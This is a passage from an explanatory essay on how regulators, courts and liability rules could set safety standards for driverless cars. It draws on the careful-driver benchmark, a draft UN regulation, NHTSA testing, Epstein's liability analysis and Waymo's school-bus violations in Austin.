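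If a regulator applied that model to the child, the model driver at 45 mph would cover 15 metres before braking and about 26 more while stopping, or 41 in all. A car that reacts in 0.2 seconds needs only about 30 metres to stop. If the child appears 35 metres ahead, that car could stop in time but the model driver could not, so a car that hit her would still have matched the careful human driver. A standard based on human ability can therefore excuse collisions that better software would prevent, unless the regulator updates the standard as the software improves.

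A broader UN regulation would cover automated driving. A UN working group approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the UN's vehicle-regulation forum, which was due to vote that June. The draft also uses the competent and careful driver as its minimum standard. The manufacturer would have to produce a safety case, which is a documented argument that its car is safe, and keep monitoring the car once it is on the road. The company would again choose the weights, but it would have to defend its choices to an approval authority before selling the car. Germany already goes further by requiring the software to weigh risks in a particular way.

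In July 2026, US federal officials announced that they were speeding up work on national performance standards for automated driving. NHTSA would have to publish a proposal and take public comments before making a standard final. American law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, and manufacturers certify their own cars instead of waiting for approval. "Drive as a careful person would" is a poor fit for that system, so NHTSA would more likely have to write a test, for example one in which a child-sized dummy moves into the lane 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph.

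Whoever wrote such tests would set some of the weights without listing them. If the test track had a child dummy and no oncoming car, a company could pass by making its planner swerve more readily, and the result would not show how much danger to an oncoming driver the planner would allow. If the test failed a car for crossing the line, the company would have a reason to keep its cars in their lane. A standard that measured the whole fleet's crash rate would leave the weights to the company, but it could hardly detect how cars behave in rare emergencies. If a case like the two-lane road came up once in ten million miles, Waymo's 200 million miles would contain about 20 of them, too few to tell reliably whether a car hits the child 40 or 55 per cent of the time.

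### Fixed road rules, mixed remedies

In *Liability Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, Epstein (2019) separates the question of what the rules of the road should be from the question of what should happen to someone who breaks them. People tend to conflate the two in disputes over Waymo. Epstein, a law professor at New York University and the University of Chicago, thinks public planners should revise the road rules as technology changes, but that the liability rules used for stagecoaches, railways and ordinary cars can stay as they are.

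He favours strict liability for harm that has already happened between strangers. Every driverless car would carry an identifier naming one party able to pay, and that party could recover its losses from suppliers. This would keep the victim out of the argument among companies that Lemley and Casey feared.

Orders to prevent future harm are harder to decide. Judges rule on injunctions by the "balance of equities", a test that Epstein calls "baffling" and thinks no court has improved in nearly 2,000 years. Regulators face the same difficulty. He advises holding the road rules constant, then choosing the mix of damages and injunctions that produces the fewest serious mistakes, counting orders that are too strict as well as those that are too weak.

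The Austin buses show why damages alone aren't enough. No child was hurt, so families had no damages to claim. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, puts the district's tickets at $300 each, so 19 of them would come to $5,700. A company could pay that and keep passing buses with little effect on its finances.

The district's demand, on the other hand, would have stopped every Waymo car in the city for more than eight hours a day. Let *p* be the probability that the fix has failed, *H* the weekly harm if it has, and *B* the weekly cost of a halt. Halting the cars is worthwhile if:

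$$pH > (1-p)B$$

*B* is the cost of an unnecessary halt. Suppose a failed fix means 1.5 violations a week, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a child. With the official value of a statistical life, *H* is about $21,000 a week. If an unnecessary halt costs passengers and the company $40,000 a week, the district should want a halt only if it is at least 65 per cent sure that the fix has failed. If each violation instead had a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing a child, the threshold would fall to about 16 per cent. These figures are invented, apart from the rate of violations and the value of a life. Uber made the same kind of comparison, without writing it down, when it decided that its car should pause before braking.

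A narrower order would be far less disruptive. It could have required Waymo to keep its cars off streets with school-bus stops at the relevant times, or to have two remote workers agree before a car passed a stopped bus. It would be worth making even if the fix had probably worked. A regulator with Waymo's data could design such an order, though a judge might struggle to.

Epstein's separation is harder to maintain inside the car. Texas law sets the rule about stop arms, but Waymo chose how to rank that rule against keeping out of a bus's way, and its ranking caused the fault. Holding the road rules constant also requires deciding whether the rule at a stop sign is what the code says or what drivers do. NHTSA chose the code in 2022. The same choice for the double yellow line would leave no exception for crossing it to avoid a child. Damages would at least give the company a reason to find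 that exception, provided it could not avoid paying for a bad swerve more easily than for hitting the child.
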